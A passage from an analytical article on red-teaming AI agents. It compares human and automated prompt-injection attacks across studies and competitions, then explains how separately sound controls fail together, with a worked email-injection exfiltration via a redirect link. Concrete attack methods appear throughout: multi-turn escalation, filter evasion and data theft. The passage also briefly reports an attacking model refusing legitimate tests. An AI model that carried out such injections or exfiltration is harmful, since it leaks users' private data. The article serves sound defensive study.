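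An attacker can easily rehearse on the target product if anyone can open an account. For a company's private assistant, the attacker may have to practise on a different model and hope the attack transfers. The attacks that DTap's agent developed against GPT-5.1 transferred more strongly to Gemini-3-Pro than to other GPT models, so the best model to practise on may come from a different developer than the target model.

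A public competition provides broader evidence on transfer. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body within NIST, summarises the results in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models, and every model failed at least once. Attacks that had worked on the more resistant models were particularly likely to work on the weaker ones, but the reverse was not true. An attacker who can't reach the real target would therefore do better to practise on a resistant model.

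### Harm spread over several messages

A conversation can be harmful even if every message in it looks harmless. Someone using a stolen account might prepare a fraud by asking the office assistant who approves payments, when that person is away, and who stands in for them, then requesting a polite payment reminder in the approver's usual style.

A filter that judges each message separately can't detect a dangerous combination of messages, even if it rates each one accurately. Suppose it rates each message's danger from 0 to 1 and blocks anything above 0.5. Four messages rated 0.2 all pass, however dangerous they are together. The filter and the scorer both need the earlier messages. If the assistant has memory, they may also need messages from earlier sessions.

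Fixed lists are also a poor way to generate such conversations. Choosing from 20 messages at each of five turns gives 20⁵ = 3.2 million sequences, most of which would make little sense because a later message has to fit what the assistant said earlier. If the assistant replies to the second message with a question, a prepared third message may not answer it, while a person can answer and continue.

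*DREAM* (2025) tested agents over many interactions and found that they fail to track malicious intent over time. Safety instructions placed at the start of a conversation did little to stop attacks that built up context gradually.

### How CAISI went from 11% to 81%

A year before it described the competition, CAISI measured how much more effective an attack can become when people tailor it to a particular model. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, used AgentDojo, the collection of simulated tasks from the previous section. In each scenario, an agent working on a legitimate task encounters data containing an attack, which succeeds if the agent completes the attacker's task. The target was the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was among the models that best resisted AgentDojo's existing attacks.

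CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute organised a red-teaming exercise to find attacks that worked on this model. The testers developed the attacks on a random subset of the user tasks in AgentDojo's office environment, then measured them on held-out tasks. The strongest new attack succeeded in 81% of cases, compared with 11% for the strongest existing one.

Testing on held-back tasks is important because an attack can exploit a quirk of the task it was developed on. The attacks also worked in AgentDojo's travel, banking and messaging environments, which suggests that the testers had found weaknesses in the model and not just in one simulated office. The result comes from a single model that is now old, so 81% is no guide to current models. It is still useful because it shows that the 11% reflected the age of the earlier attacks as much as the strength of the model.

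CAISI also tested repeated attempts at five malicious tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to an untrusted address to stealing files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57% after one try at each attack and 80% after 25.

If every attack had an independent 57% chance of success on each try, nearly all would succeed within 25 tries. The rate reached only 80% because some attacks worked often while others rarely or never did. An average also doesn't show which attacks succeeded. CAISI found a high success rate for downloading and running a malicious program, which could lead to many further attacks, and a low one for stealing large amounts of data.

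An attacker can use extra attempts to repeat an attack or to adapt it. Trying the same attacks 25 times helped because the model's responses vary randomly, while the increase from 11% to 81% came from changing the attack.

### Google's tests of Gemini

Google DeepMind continuously runs its adaptive attacks against past, current and future versions of Gemini. A static set of attacks is still worth running alongside them, because an adaptive program can use its attempts to improve a poor idea and miss an old attack that works.

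A low attack success rate on a static test set can be badly misleading. Damianakis and Psounis cite tests of twelve defences. Most had originally reported success rates near zero, but most failed more than 90% of the time once the attacker adapted. In another study they cite, attackers with access to the models' internals broke each of the eight agent defences more than half the time.

Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, describes how this work has continued in Google's office products. New attacks come from human testers, automated attack programs, outside researchers and public reports. Google reproduces each one, generates variants and runs simulated attacks on products such as Gmail and Docs with a defence switched on and then off. Comparing the two runs measures what the defence adds against those attacks, but not what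 an attacker could achieve by studying the defence and designing a new attack around it. Gavish gives no success rates, so outsiders can't tell how far Gemini has improved by this measure.

### How much of the loop can software run?

Much of the work on attacking agents still relies on attacks written by hand, or on simple tests such as summarising a text that contains a malicious instruction, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). Developers of leading models have gone further. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), the paper behind the competition, notes that evaluations of frontier models have already used Shade, a trained attack program from the company Gray Swan.

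GPT-Red is a larger example, which OpenAI trained against a varied group of target models that were learning to resist it at the same time. GPT-Red earned a reward for each valid attack that worked, and the targets earned one for resisting and finishing their original task. As the targets improved, old attacks stopped working and GPT-Red had to find new ones. It later found attacks that worked on real systems, including an AI-powered vending machine. OpenAI reports that it also finds more successful attacks than human testers do.

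A program that learns from a score can learn to exploit mistakes in the scoring. For example, an attacker who controls one web page can't rewrite the agent's search tool, but a program might do so in a simulation and be credited with a success. Wallace and colleagues therefore place each attack in a fixed position and use software rules and language models to reject invalid ones. Any adaptive tester with an unreliable scorer may find the kinds of replies that the scorer wrongly counts as successes and elicit more of them, producing false alarms at a higher rate than a static list would.

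The security company Dreadnode has automated a different part of the work with an agent that takes a goal in ordinary language, selects attack programs and transformations, runs them, scores the replies and writes up the findings (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026, *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*). They tested it on Llama Scout, Meta's mid-size open model released in April 2025. The agent ran 674 attacks on 68 goals in about three hours, and the operator wrote no code. The attacks took 7,727 trials, or about 11 each, because the programs revise their prompts as they go.

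The reported success rate was 85%, but the results table shows that only 59.5% of the attacks were full jailbreaks. It lists 401 full jailbreaks, 20 cases of partial compliance and 253 refusals. The 85% matches the 573 attacks that produced a "finding", which include at most 421 full or partial successes. The other 152 must be replies that the table counts as refusals, apparently because the scorer gave them a low severity rating instead of none. One model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, both wrote the attacks and judged the replies, so its blind spots could affect both the attacks and the scoring.

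Dheekonda and colleagues also used the results to work out which defences Llama Scout has. By their measure, requests framed with a role or a false set of rules succeeded every time, unaltered requests 80% of the time, and requests written in Base64, a code that represents data as letters and digits, 75% of the time. They concluded that the model has some defence against encoded text and little against role-play. The role-play result is fairly convincing, but the lower rate for Base64 could equally mean that the model sometimes failed to decode the request. A tester would need to read the replies to tell whether the model had refused the request or misread it.

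The multi-turn results are more informative. Crescendo, an attack program that starts with innocent questions and gradually moves towards the harmful request, needed an average of 9.4 trials per goal. Tree of Attacks with Pruning, which drafts several versions of a prompt and develops the most promising ones, needed 25.4. Software can evidently escalate a conversation gradually, at least against this model.

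The test was narrow in other ways. Dreadnode's agent has more than 45 attack programs and 450 transformations, but used only three programs and four transformations. All 68 goals concerned harmful content or bias, and the target was a model without documents, tools or filters. Unlike the tester of the office assistant, the agent therefore never had to work out which part of an application had stopped it. The company estimates that a full assessment takes days.

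The model that directs the tests can also refuse a test. Dheekonda said in Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* that the directing agent sometimes mistook a legitimate test for a harmful request and declined to set it up. The most sensitive subjects, such as self-harm and weapons, are the most likely to cause these refusals, which could leave gaps where a developer most needs to test. When OpenAI compared sequential and independent attempts, it avoided this problem by using an internal model without the usual refusals, an option most testers don't have.

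Dreadnode has not formally compared its agent's choices with those of experts. Dheekonda thinks skilled people still do better at long chains of reasoning, social engineering that depends on context, and new kinds of attack with little history to learn from.

### Adaptive does not mean manual

Whether an attack is adaptive depends on whether new information changes it. Who writes it is a separate matter.

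| | Written in advance | Revised during the test |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Attack templates in a benchmark | The session on the office assistant |
| Software | Promptfoo's tests without a retry strategy | GPT-Red and Crescendo |

Some adaptive programs don't read replies. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* includes a method that uses an open model's internal values to calculate which changes to the text would make the attack more likely to work. An attack can also stop being adaptive. Once CAISI's testers had finished their 81% attack, anyone could add it to a static test set, where it would become less informative as developers trained new models to resist it.

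Confusing the two distinctions leads to unfair comparisons. If people revise their attacks while a program works through a fixed list, the people have two advantages, and we can't tell from the result which one mattered. The increase from 11% to 81% that CAISI found is strong evidence that fitting attacks to the target helps, but it doesn't show that people are better attackers than software, because no program had the same chance to adapt.

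## Do people or programs find more weaknesses?

Two studies give different answers, partly because they compared different kinds of attackers and counted successes in different units. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) found that people who automated their attacks solved more challenges than people who typed them by hand. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that, in the scenarios where human attackers could be compared with a search program, the humans succeeded in all of them and the program in about two thirds.

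### Crucible: players with and without programs

Crucible is a free website where the security company Dreadnode hosts capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles that usually ask the player to extract a hidden string from a system. In the LLM challenges, the string may be in a chatbot's system prompt or in a database table that the chatbot is supposed to protect. Players can type into a chat window or send requests from a program, for which Dreadnode provides sample code. Mulla and colleagues analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 of these challenges, from February 2024 to March 2025.

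The study's main unit is the user-challenge pair, which covers all of one user's attempts at one challenge. Users solved the challenge in 69.5% of the 347 pairs that involved any automation and in 47.6% of the pairs that involved none. The success rate was 76.9% in the 160 pairs where the user relied on automation alone, and 63.1% in the 187 where the user also worked by hand. The abstract gives 5.2% as the share of users who automated, but it is the share of pairs (347 of 6,627).

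The researchers inferred which attempts were automated without asking the users. They split each user's attempts into sessions, starting a new one after any gap of more than five minutes. A session with over 1,000 requests, or more than 40 in a minute, counted as automated, and one with ten or fewer usually counted as manual. For less obvious sessions, they trained a classifier on features such as the number of requests and the regularity of their timing, then had two language models read the suspicious ones. Claude 3.7 flagged 580 sessions and GPT-4o flagged 881, so they disagreed about at least 301. Mulla and colleagues accept that they probably labelled some manual sessions as automated.

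A bigger problem is that these rules tie the label to persistence. Someone who gives up after three prompts counts as a manual failure, while someone who sends 600 requests will probably count as automated and has had 200 times as many chances to succeed.

The difference in effort was very large. Mulla and colleagues report averages of 472.5 attempts per automated session and 8.0 per manual session. The first figure can't be right as stated, because 868 automated sessions of that length would add up to about 410,000 attempts, almost twice the whole dataset. The averages do fit if they describe user-challenge pairs:

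347 × 472.5 + 6,280 × 8.0 ≈ 214,200.

On that reading, users who automated made about 59 times as many attempts per challenge as those who didn't.

The users also chose whether to automate. People who can write an attack program probably have more security experience than the average visitor, and they might have done better by hand too. But their choice of challenges doesn't explain the gap. If the manual users had attempted the 30 challenges in the same proportions as the automators, their success rate would still have been about 48%. Automators also had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 challenges, although on many of these only a few people automated.

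Some of the selection effects make automation look less effective than it is. A user who solves a challenge by hand in two minutes has no reason to write a program, so the people who used both methods had often already failed by hand. This may be why their success rate was lower than that of users who used only automation.

The classification looks least reliable for a challenge called popcorn, in which players try to read a protected database table through a chatbot. The researchers classed 85% of its users as automators, perhaps partly because database commands look like the output of a program. Their results table lists no manual solves of popcorn, yet the text compares the automated solving time with a manual time of 167 minutes.

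### Were the manual players faster?

Mulla and colleagues write that manual players, when they succeeded, were often 5.2 times faster than players who used automation. But the median times they give are 11.6 minutes with automation and 1.5 minutes without, a ratio of 7.7. They don't explain why the two ratios differ.

Neither ratio shows that a person would beat a program on the same challenge. The medians include only successful attacks, and the easiest challenges produce many quick manual solves that nobody would bother to automate. Solving time also runs from the first attempt to the successful one, including breaks. A user who tries a few prompts, spends an evening writing a program and then succeeds within a minute has a solving time of several hours.

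The results by challenge type are also hard to interpret. The researchers say that automation excels at systematic exploration, but manual players were faster by a median of 13 minutes on the challenges the researchers put in that category. On one of these, manual solves took 3.9 minutes and automated ones 25.8. Automation may raise the chance of eventually solving such a challenge without producing a faster solution. For some challenges, though, the comparison is based on only one or two automated solves.

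All the researchers work for Dreadnode, which develops the testing agent described in the previous section and benefits if readers conclude that automation works better. They discuss the selection problem in the body of the paper, but in the abstract they present the whole gap as an advantage of automation. The study is good evidence that persistent users with programs solve more challenges than casual users without them, but a company can't use it to estimate how much its existing testers would gain from automating.

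### A crowd against one search program

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, ran the tests of twelve defences mentioned in the previous section. The defences work by adding instructions to the prompt, training the model on known attacks, filtering the text, or using a secret check to see whether an attacker has taken control. MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, failed only 2% of the time against AgentDojo's fixed attacks but 96% of the time against an adaptive search, so a static test can greatly understate how often a defence fails. The most resistant filter, PIGuard, still failed 71% of the time.

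The search program keeps a pool of earlier attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro reads a few of them along with the target's responses and writes new versions. Another language model scores the results from 1 to 10. The program keeps strong attacks of different lengths and kinds so that it doesn't refine only one idea. It can send up to 800 queries per scenario.

The human attackers came from a public competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. They typed injections into a web page and watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it responded. Each scenario combined an AgentDojo task with a particular model and defence, and 29 scenarios appeared in both the competition and the automated tests. At least one participant succeeded in each of these 29 scenarios, while the automated search succeeded in 20 (69%).

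This comparison is between many people and a single run of the program. If each participant has only a 5% chance of breaking a scenario, the earlier formula for repeated tries gives a 99.4% chance that at least one of 100 independent participants succeeds.

The program would gain from repetition in the same way. If a single run has a 30% chance of succeeding on a hard scenario, ten independent runs have a 97% chance of at least one success. Nasr and colleagues say that results vary a lot between runs and think several runs would significantly help the search. Longer runs might not help much, since the search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries.

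They also describe the crowd as more efficient, and report that the best participant needed as few as 50 queries. But the query limit in that comparison appears to apply to each participant separately. If 100 people each send 50 queries, the target receives 5,000, more than six times the program's limit.

The result is much closer when the program is compared with individuals. Only three participants tried all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the program, and the program beat the other two participants. A two-scenario lead could easily be luck, and choosing the best of three people after seeing the results again favours the human side.

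Other differences favoured the program. To score points, participants had to make the agent complete both the user's legitimate task and the attacker's, whereas the program only needed the attacker's. The main results use the easier rule for both, but participants had still been aiming for the harder goal. Participants also didn't know which defence they faced, if any, while the program received the confidence scores of the filters it was attacking. Participants could also give up on a scenario at any time. The evidence suggests that a large crowd finds attacks that one search run misses, and that one skilled person and one search run are about equally good.

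The disagreement with Crucible now looks much smaller. Crucible's automators were people who wrote and revised their own programs, and more than half of the 347 pairs included manual work. Mulla and colleagues compared individuals who used such programs with individuals who didn't, while Nasr and colleagues compared a crowd with a program that ran without human help.

### Why some defended systems failed more often

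For each defence in the competition, participants attacked the same task with the defence on and with it off. In some results, the defence appears to have made matters worse.

| Defence | Model | Success rate without it | Success rate with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard, a filter | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.3% | 23.8% |
| Spotlighting, which marks trusted text | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.8% | 43.7% |
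| Spotlighting | Grok 4 | 10.9% | 2.7% |
| MELON, which runs the agent again with a different request | Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning | 11.1% | 0.4% |

These rates measure the share of submissions that succeeded, so they depend on who submitted and how often. In the following invented example, the defence lowers the success rate of both beginners and experts, yet the overall rate doubles because most beginners give up.

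| | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 45 of 900 (5%) | 4 of 200 (2%) |
| Experts | 50 of 100 (50%) | 90 of 300 (30%) |
| Everyone | 95 of 1,000 (9.5%) | 94 of 500 (18.8%) |

The prizes could also have distorted the success rates. Participants earned more for shorter injections, and the shortest successful one in each challenge won $200. Someone who had already broken a system had a reason to keep submitting shorter versions of the same attack, and each version that worked raised the success rate. Participants could also use what they learned from one version of a task to attack the other.

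The search program gives a cleaner comparison because it followed the same procedure every time. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, it succeeded in 100% of scenarios with no defence, 99% with Spotlighting, 94% with PromptGuard and 89% with MELON. These defences helped little, but there is no sign that they did harm. In three cases with other models, the search succeeded more often with a defence than without one. Against MetaSecAlign, its success rate rose from 96% to 99% with Spotlighting, and by the same amount with Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the outside text. That difference is about two scenarios out of 80 and could easily be chance. Against GPT-5 Mini, the rate rose from 75% to 81% with a filter from Protect AI. However, the researchers excluded tasks from the filter's results if it removed information the attacker needed to complete them, so the two percentages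 cover different tasks.

A defence could still do harm in principle, for example if its extra instructions confused the model. To find out, researchers would need to randomly assign attackers to the defended or undefended version and give them all the same number of attempts.

### How the unit changes the winner

In Crucible's data, either people or programs can look more successful, depending on what counts as one trial. The attempts in the table below come from the reconstruction above. In the last row, a challenge counts as solved if anyone in the group solved it.

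| Unit | Manual only | Any automation | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 6.0% led to a solve | 0.15% led to a solve | Manual |
| One user on one challenge | 47.6% | 69.5% | Automation |
| One challenge, any user | 28 of 30 | 29 of 30 | Almost equal |

Manual users needed about 17 attempts per solve and automators about 680. An automated attempt may cost a fraction of a cent and take a second, so this difference doesn't make manual users 40 times better. Attempts would be a good measure of efficiency if each one were expensive or likely to alert the defender. For instance, an attacker who sends 680 strange emails to one employee will probably attract attention.

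Counting users suits a company that wants to know what one more tester would achieve. Counting the challenges that anyone solved best reflects the risk to a public product, which fails if a single attacker gets through. But that count depends heavily on the number of participants. About 21 people worked by hand on the two challenges that no manual user solved, and only about two people automated their attempts at the one that no automator solved. With more participants, both groups might have solved all 30.

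The 100% that the crowd reached in the study by Nasr and colleagues, and the 75% that one person reached, are the best results out of many testers. A company that can hire three testers should not expect to match the crowd, and it can't know in advance whether any of the three will do as well as the person who reached 75%.

### Competitions with newer models

Public competitions run by the security company Gray Swan show how much these units can differ. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one with 44 scenarios and four weekly waves of new attack goals. Automated judges scored the attacks, and experts at the UK AI Security Institute decided appeals. OpenAI's o3 was added late, which may have inflated the success rate of attacks against it, presumably because participants had already practised on other models.

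*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* describes a later competition, the one CAISI summarised, in which participants had to make an agent perform a harmful action and conceal it in its final reply. They succeeded in 8,648 of 271,588 attempts (3.2%). They could test an attack privately before submitting it for judging, so the success rate per submission was higher, at 12.8%. The rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Yet at least one attack succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

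A few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on these results. The researchers found five families of nearly identical attacks that worked across several scenarios and models, and four of the five each came from a single participant. The largest family worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models, and the competition might have missed it without the one participant who found it.

Neither competition included an automated attacker, but OpenAI later tested GPT-Red, a model it trained to carry out attacks, on an internal copy of the more recent competition. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, while people succeeded in 13%. At face value, this reverses the result from Nasr and colleagues.

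The human figure of 13% may be an average over participants or attempts, or the result of rerunning old attacks, which often fail the second time. It almost certainly doesn't mean that the whole crowd failed in the other 87% of scenarios, because participants in the original competition succeeded in 35% of scenarios even against Claude Opus 4.5, the model they broke in the fewest. Wallace and colleagues also found that GPT-5.5 roughly matched the human attackers when it wrote just one attack. That would be very surprising if the human figure combined the best efforts of hundreds of people, but it is plausible if the figure describes a typical attempt.

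The published comparison therefore supports only the conclusion that GPT-Red does much better than a typical human attempt at this kind of attack. It doesn't show that GPT-Red finds more weaknesses than a crowd of people or the best participants. OpenAI also has an interest in the result, and it used as much computing power to train GPT-Red as it did for some of its largest reinforcement learning runs. It plans to keep using human testers alongside the program.

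University researchers Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) report supporting evidence in *Agent Against Agent*, using an attack program that needs far fewer resources. The program, PIMiner, was part of the earlier comparison of technique coverage and builds a library of strategies from its past successes and failures. The researchers tested it on 21 scenarios from the same competition, after letting it practise on the other 20. With about ten queries per scenario, it succeeded in 76.2% of scenarios against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 61.9% against GPT-5.1 and 42.9% against Claude Sonnet 4.5.

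The competition data allow a rough comparison at the same number of queries. Human attempts succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.0% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5. If every attempt had the same independent chance, ten attempts would succeed at least once with probability

1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 59% and 1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 10%.

PIMiner did better in both cases. The human figures probably overstate people's success, because some scenarios were much harder than others and repeated attempts on a hard one add little. However, the human average includes many beginners, and PIMiner had practised on 20 scenarios of the same type. The crowd also broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in every scenario, while PIMiner failed in about a quarter of its 21 scenarios.

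OpenAI makes a similar claim about an earlier trained attacker, which it used on its Atlas browser agent. It says the attacker can find new, realistic prompt injections from start to finish, unlike most earlier automated work.

The 2026 results weaken the case that people find more weaknesses than programs do. The search that lost to the crowd in 2025 used a general-purpose model that had no training for the task and no memory of other scenarios. Of the newer programs, GPT-Red is trained for the task and PIMiner carries memory over from other scenarios. A good program probably now beats most individual people at attacks where the goal and the place to insert the text are already fixed. It is unclear whether it also beats a large crowd, because no published study appears to have run the newer programs and a crowd under the same rules and reported how many scenarios each broke.

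### What nobody has measured

Total success rates don't show whether the two methods find different weaknesses. Suppose a program finds 20 weaknesses in the office assistant and human testers find 12. If all 12 are among the program's 20, the company could have saved the testers' fees. If only six are, dropping the testers would leave the other six undiscovered. None of the studies above reports this overlap for a whole application.

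The overlap would also give a rough idea of what both methods missed. If the program and the testers found weaknesses independently, the estimated total would be

20 × 12 / 6 = 40.

People and the program together found 26 weaknesses, so about 14 would remain. The real number remaining would probably be higher, because weaknesses that are easy for a program to find are often easy for people too, which makes the overlap between their findings larger than chance would.

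To calculate an overlap, researchers need a common way to decide when two attacks exploit the same weakness. Damianakis and Psounis point out that developers of leading attack programs have judged the variety of attacks by inspection or used unpublished lists of strategies, so nobody can compare the coverage of these programs. Damianakis and Psounis have their own list of techniques that could help, but they have used it only to compare programs with each other, not with people.

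Costs are equally hard to compare. The later Gray Swan competition had a prize pool of $40,000, or less than $5 per successful attack. The figure is that low because most of the 464 participants worked for little or nothing. A company that hired as many professionals for three weeks would pay far more. For automated attacks, the cost per query leaves out the cost of training the attacker. Wang and colleagues say that training a program by reinforcement learning often takes tens of thousands of queries.

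The targets have also been simpler than real applications. In the later Gray Swan competition, each attacker controlled one fixed piece of text, knew exactly which action the agent should take and had a single turn to cause it. Someone attacking the office assistant would first have to decide what was worth stealing and whether to get in through mail, documents or memory. People may have their largest advantage in making those decisions, but an experiment can't detect that advantage if the decisions are fixed in advance. GPT-Red was tested in more realistic conditions when it attacked a working vending machine. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red cut the price of an expensive item, ordered a new product to sell at a loss and cancelled another customer's order. No human team attacked the same machine for comparison.

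Researchers also know little about how people work in these contests, according to *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (2025). For *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), a study of conventional cybersecurity, researchers ran an in-person contest, recorded 2,299 messages between players and an AI assistant, and then gave the same challenges to four autonomous agent systems. A similar study of an LLM application could randomly assign testers of similar skill to work by hand or with automation, run autonomous programs several times on the same budget, and compare the distinct weaknesses that each approach found.

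## Why can controls that work separately fail together?

The tester who attacked the office assistant by hand got a private project code onto an employee's screen but couldn't get it out of the company, because the link filter removed her link and the mail tool was off. The table shows what a stranger's email could do under different settings for outside mail and the mail tool, with document search and the link filter on.

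| Outside mail (A) | Mail tool (F) | Can a stranger's email make the assistant send out the code? |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | No |
| On | Off | No, because the model can't send anything |
| Off | On | No, because the email never reaches the model |
| On | On | Yes |

An interaction failure appears only when two or more elements are in particular states at once. Neither switch causes this leak alone, so a tester who starts with both off and then turns on each one separately will get three safe results and may never try both together. By contrast, a mail tool that sometimes picks the wrong recipient has an ordinary fault, because it misbehaves whether or not outside mail is on.

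Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, ran this kind of four-row test, without an attacker, on agents that update their own memory, instructions and tools. For each user request, they took two updates to different parts of the agent and ran the agent with neither update, each one alone, and both. They kept a pair only if the agent was safe in the first three cases and neither update alone made it less useful. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, 22 of the 157 remaining pairs failed when both updates were on. On two other benchmarks, 2 of 11 and 19 of 1,243 pairs failed.

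Some failures occurred only when three updates were combined. The researchers tested all eight combinations for each of 716 sets of three updates. In 18 sets, only the full combination broke a safety rule, so testing every pair would have missed these failures.

Random variation can produce the same results. If an agent broke a rule in 2% of runs whatever its settings, about 2% of the pairs that passed three single runs would fail the fourth, even if the updates did not interact. Zhang and colleagues therefore also checked the agent's tool calls and their effects for evidence that the failure required both updates. That evidence matters most for the benchmark with 19 failures, where the rate was only 1.5%.

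### A leak with no broken control

In the truth table, the administrator can prevent the leak by keeping the mail tool off. Suppose he does, and the company also adds an input check. The assistant now has three controls with these specifications:

- The input check looks for attacks in what the employee types.
- Document search returns only documents that the employee may open.
- The link filter removes links to addresses outside the company.

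The company also has a web address that the marketing team uses to count clicks. It records each visit and forwards the visitor to whatever site the link names.

A stranger emails the employee an instruction disguised as a business notice. She asks for a summary of her inbox, and the input check correctly finds nothing wrong with her request. The model follows the stranger's instruction and searches for a contract, which document search returns because she is allowed to open it. The model then writes a link that contains part of the contract. The link begins with the marketing address, so the filter leaves it in place. When she clicks it, the marketing page forwards her browser, along with the private text, to the stranger's site.

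All three controls would pass their own tests. The leak happens because the developers relied on each one for more than it guarantees.

| Control | What it guarantees | What the developers relied on it for |
|---|---|---|
| Input check | The typed request contains no known attack | No attack reaches the model |
| Document search | The employee may open the document | The employee wants the document |
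| Link filter | The link begins with a company address | The text stays inside the company |

Zheng and Yang (2026), in *CONTINUITY*, make this idea precise by writing each control as a contract,

*C*ᵢ = (*A*ᵢ, *G*ᵢ, *P*ᵢ, *M*ᵢ),

where *A* is what the control assumes about its input, *G* is what it guarantees about its output, *P* is the information it must leave unchanged and *M* is the set of changes it may make. Controls combine safely if earlier guarantees satisfy later assumptions and something independent checks every permitted change. In the office assistant, the company could stop this particular leak by closing the gap in any one row, for example by making the link filter check where a link finally leads.

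The gap in the document search row is common in agents. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take there. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang describe the result as a confused deputy, a long-standing computer security term for a program tricked into misusing its authority. In the document search example, the employee gives the assistant access to her documents, and the stranger's text gets the assistant to use that access for him.

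### Older versions of the problem

Telephone engineers call this problem feature interaction. Suppose a parent blocks calls from the home phone to a certain number, and a neighbour has forwarded her own phone to that number. A child who calls the neighbour will reach the blocked number. Neither feature is faulty, because call blocking checks the number the child dialled and call forwarding does what the neighbour asked. The company's marketing address defeats the link filter in the same way.

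Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, made a similar argument about accidents in *Engineering a Safer World* (2012). Accidents can result from interactions between components that all work as specified, so making each component more reliable doesn't necessarily make the system safer. The loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander in 1999 is an example. Investigators concluded that the software had probably mistaken a brief sensor signal, produced as the landing legs unfolded, for a touchdown and shut down the engines too early.

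In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) apply this way of thinking to AI. They argue that current red teaming concentrates on flaws in individual models and overlooks failures that emerge when models, users and other software interact. They want testers to examine the whole system at seven stages, from the first idea to retirement, and to ask during design how its components could interact unexpectedly. Citing Leveson's book, they also recommend that people who test the system and people who test the model regularly exchange findings.

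The argument is persuasive, but Majumdar and colleagues report no experiments and don't explain how to choose which interactions to test. They leave tools for mapping interactions to future work, and they acknowledge that methods from conventional security may not carry over to systems that behave probabilistically. The survey *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) finds a similar gap in benchmarks, many of which still test a single boundary, such as the one between the model and its tools, even though real failures cross several.

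### How interactions cause failures

The marketing link worked because the developers relied on a check that no control performed. The same thing can happen when a control can observe only part of an action. *AGATE* (2026) notes that software that inspects an agent's tool calls may not detect what other programs or remote services do afterwards. If the software approves a request to run a script, something else has to limit what the script does.

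A filter and a model can also process the same input differently. A filter built for English may miss an instruction in Polish that the model can follow, and a text-only filter will miss words in an image. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang add that attackers can change characters or word boundaries to hide a phrase from a filter while keeping its meaning. A better model can make this worse because it may handle more languages and formats than the filter does. Developers can convert every input to a standard form before it reaches either component, and block whatever the filter can't process. The office assistant would then have to reject some scanned invoices and foreign-language emails.

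Controls can also fail together when one component trusts another's output. In an example from Zheng and Yang, a control approves a payment of 5,000 to "merchant 9" and another component looks up that merchant's bank account. If the lookup returns an attacker's account, a later control may still find that the tool is permitted, the amount matches the approval and the digital signature is valid. The signature proves which component produced the data, but not that the account belongs to the merchant.

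*CoSA* (2026) measured how often handoffs of this kind lead to violations in agents with skills, which are packages of instructions and code that users can add. Agents committed security violations in 41 of 60 requests (68%) when they could use a selected combination of skills, compared with 5 of 60 when they had only one skill from the combination. They completed 55 tasks in both conditions, so a test of task completion would have shown no difference. The researchers selected the combinations, and users who combine skills at random may see a much lower violation rate. A recurring cause of the violations was that one skill used another's output without checking that the security conditions still held.

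Capabilities that are useful and work properly on their own can be dangerous in combination. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. The attacker can put an instruction in the untrusted content that makes the agent send him the private data. If any one of the three capabilities is missing, this kind of theft fails.

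Two changes that are harmless separately can also cause a failure together, even without an attacker. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, one update adds Bob to a group of authorised users and another adds a bank account to the agent's memory. An existing rule lets everyone in the group use stored accounts, so Bob can now use the new account, although nobody decided that he should.

One control's messages can help an attacker defeat another. Suppose the link filter replaces each removed link with a notice that only company addresses are allowed. The notice explains the missing link to an employee, but an attacker practising on a test account learns from it to look for a company address that forwards elsewhere. In the manual session, the filter removed links without a notice, so the tester needed an extra experiment to learn that a filter probably existed. Developers can show users a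 generic message and log the details, but honest users will then find it harder to correct their mistakes.

Fixes can also create new ways to attack the system. The company might respond to the leak by extending the input check to incoming mail. The check holds back each suspicious email and sends the employee a notice that quotes its first few lines, so that she can recognise a false alarm. When she next asks for a summary, the assistant reads the notice. The stranger's words now arrive in a message from the company's own security software, and the model may be more likely to follow them there than in the original email. The old attack no longer reaches the model directly, so a developer who retests only that path will conclude that the fix works. Majumdar and colleagues recommend checking that a fix doesn't introduce new problems.

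### Do more layers solve the problem?

A common response to an unreliable control is to add another. Suppose a company has three filters that each miss 10% of attacks. If their misses are independent, the chance that an attack gets past all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

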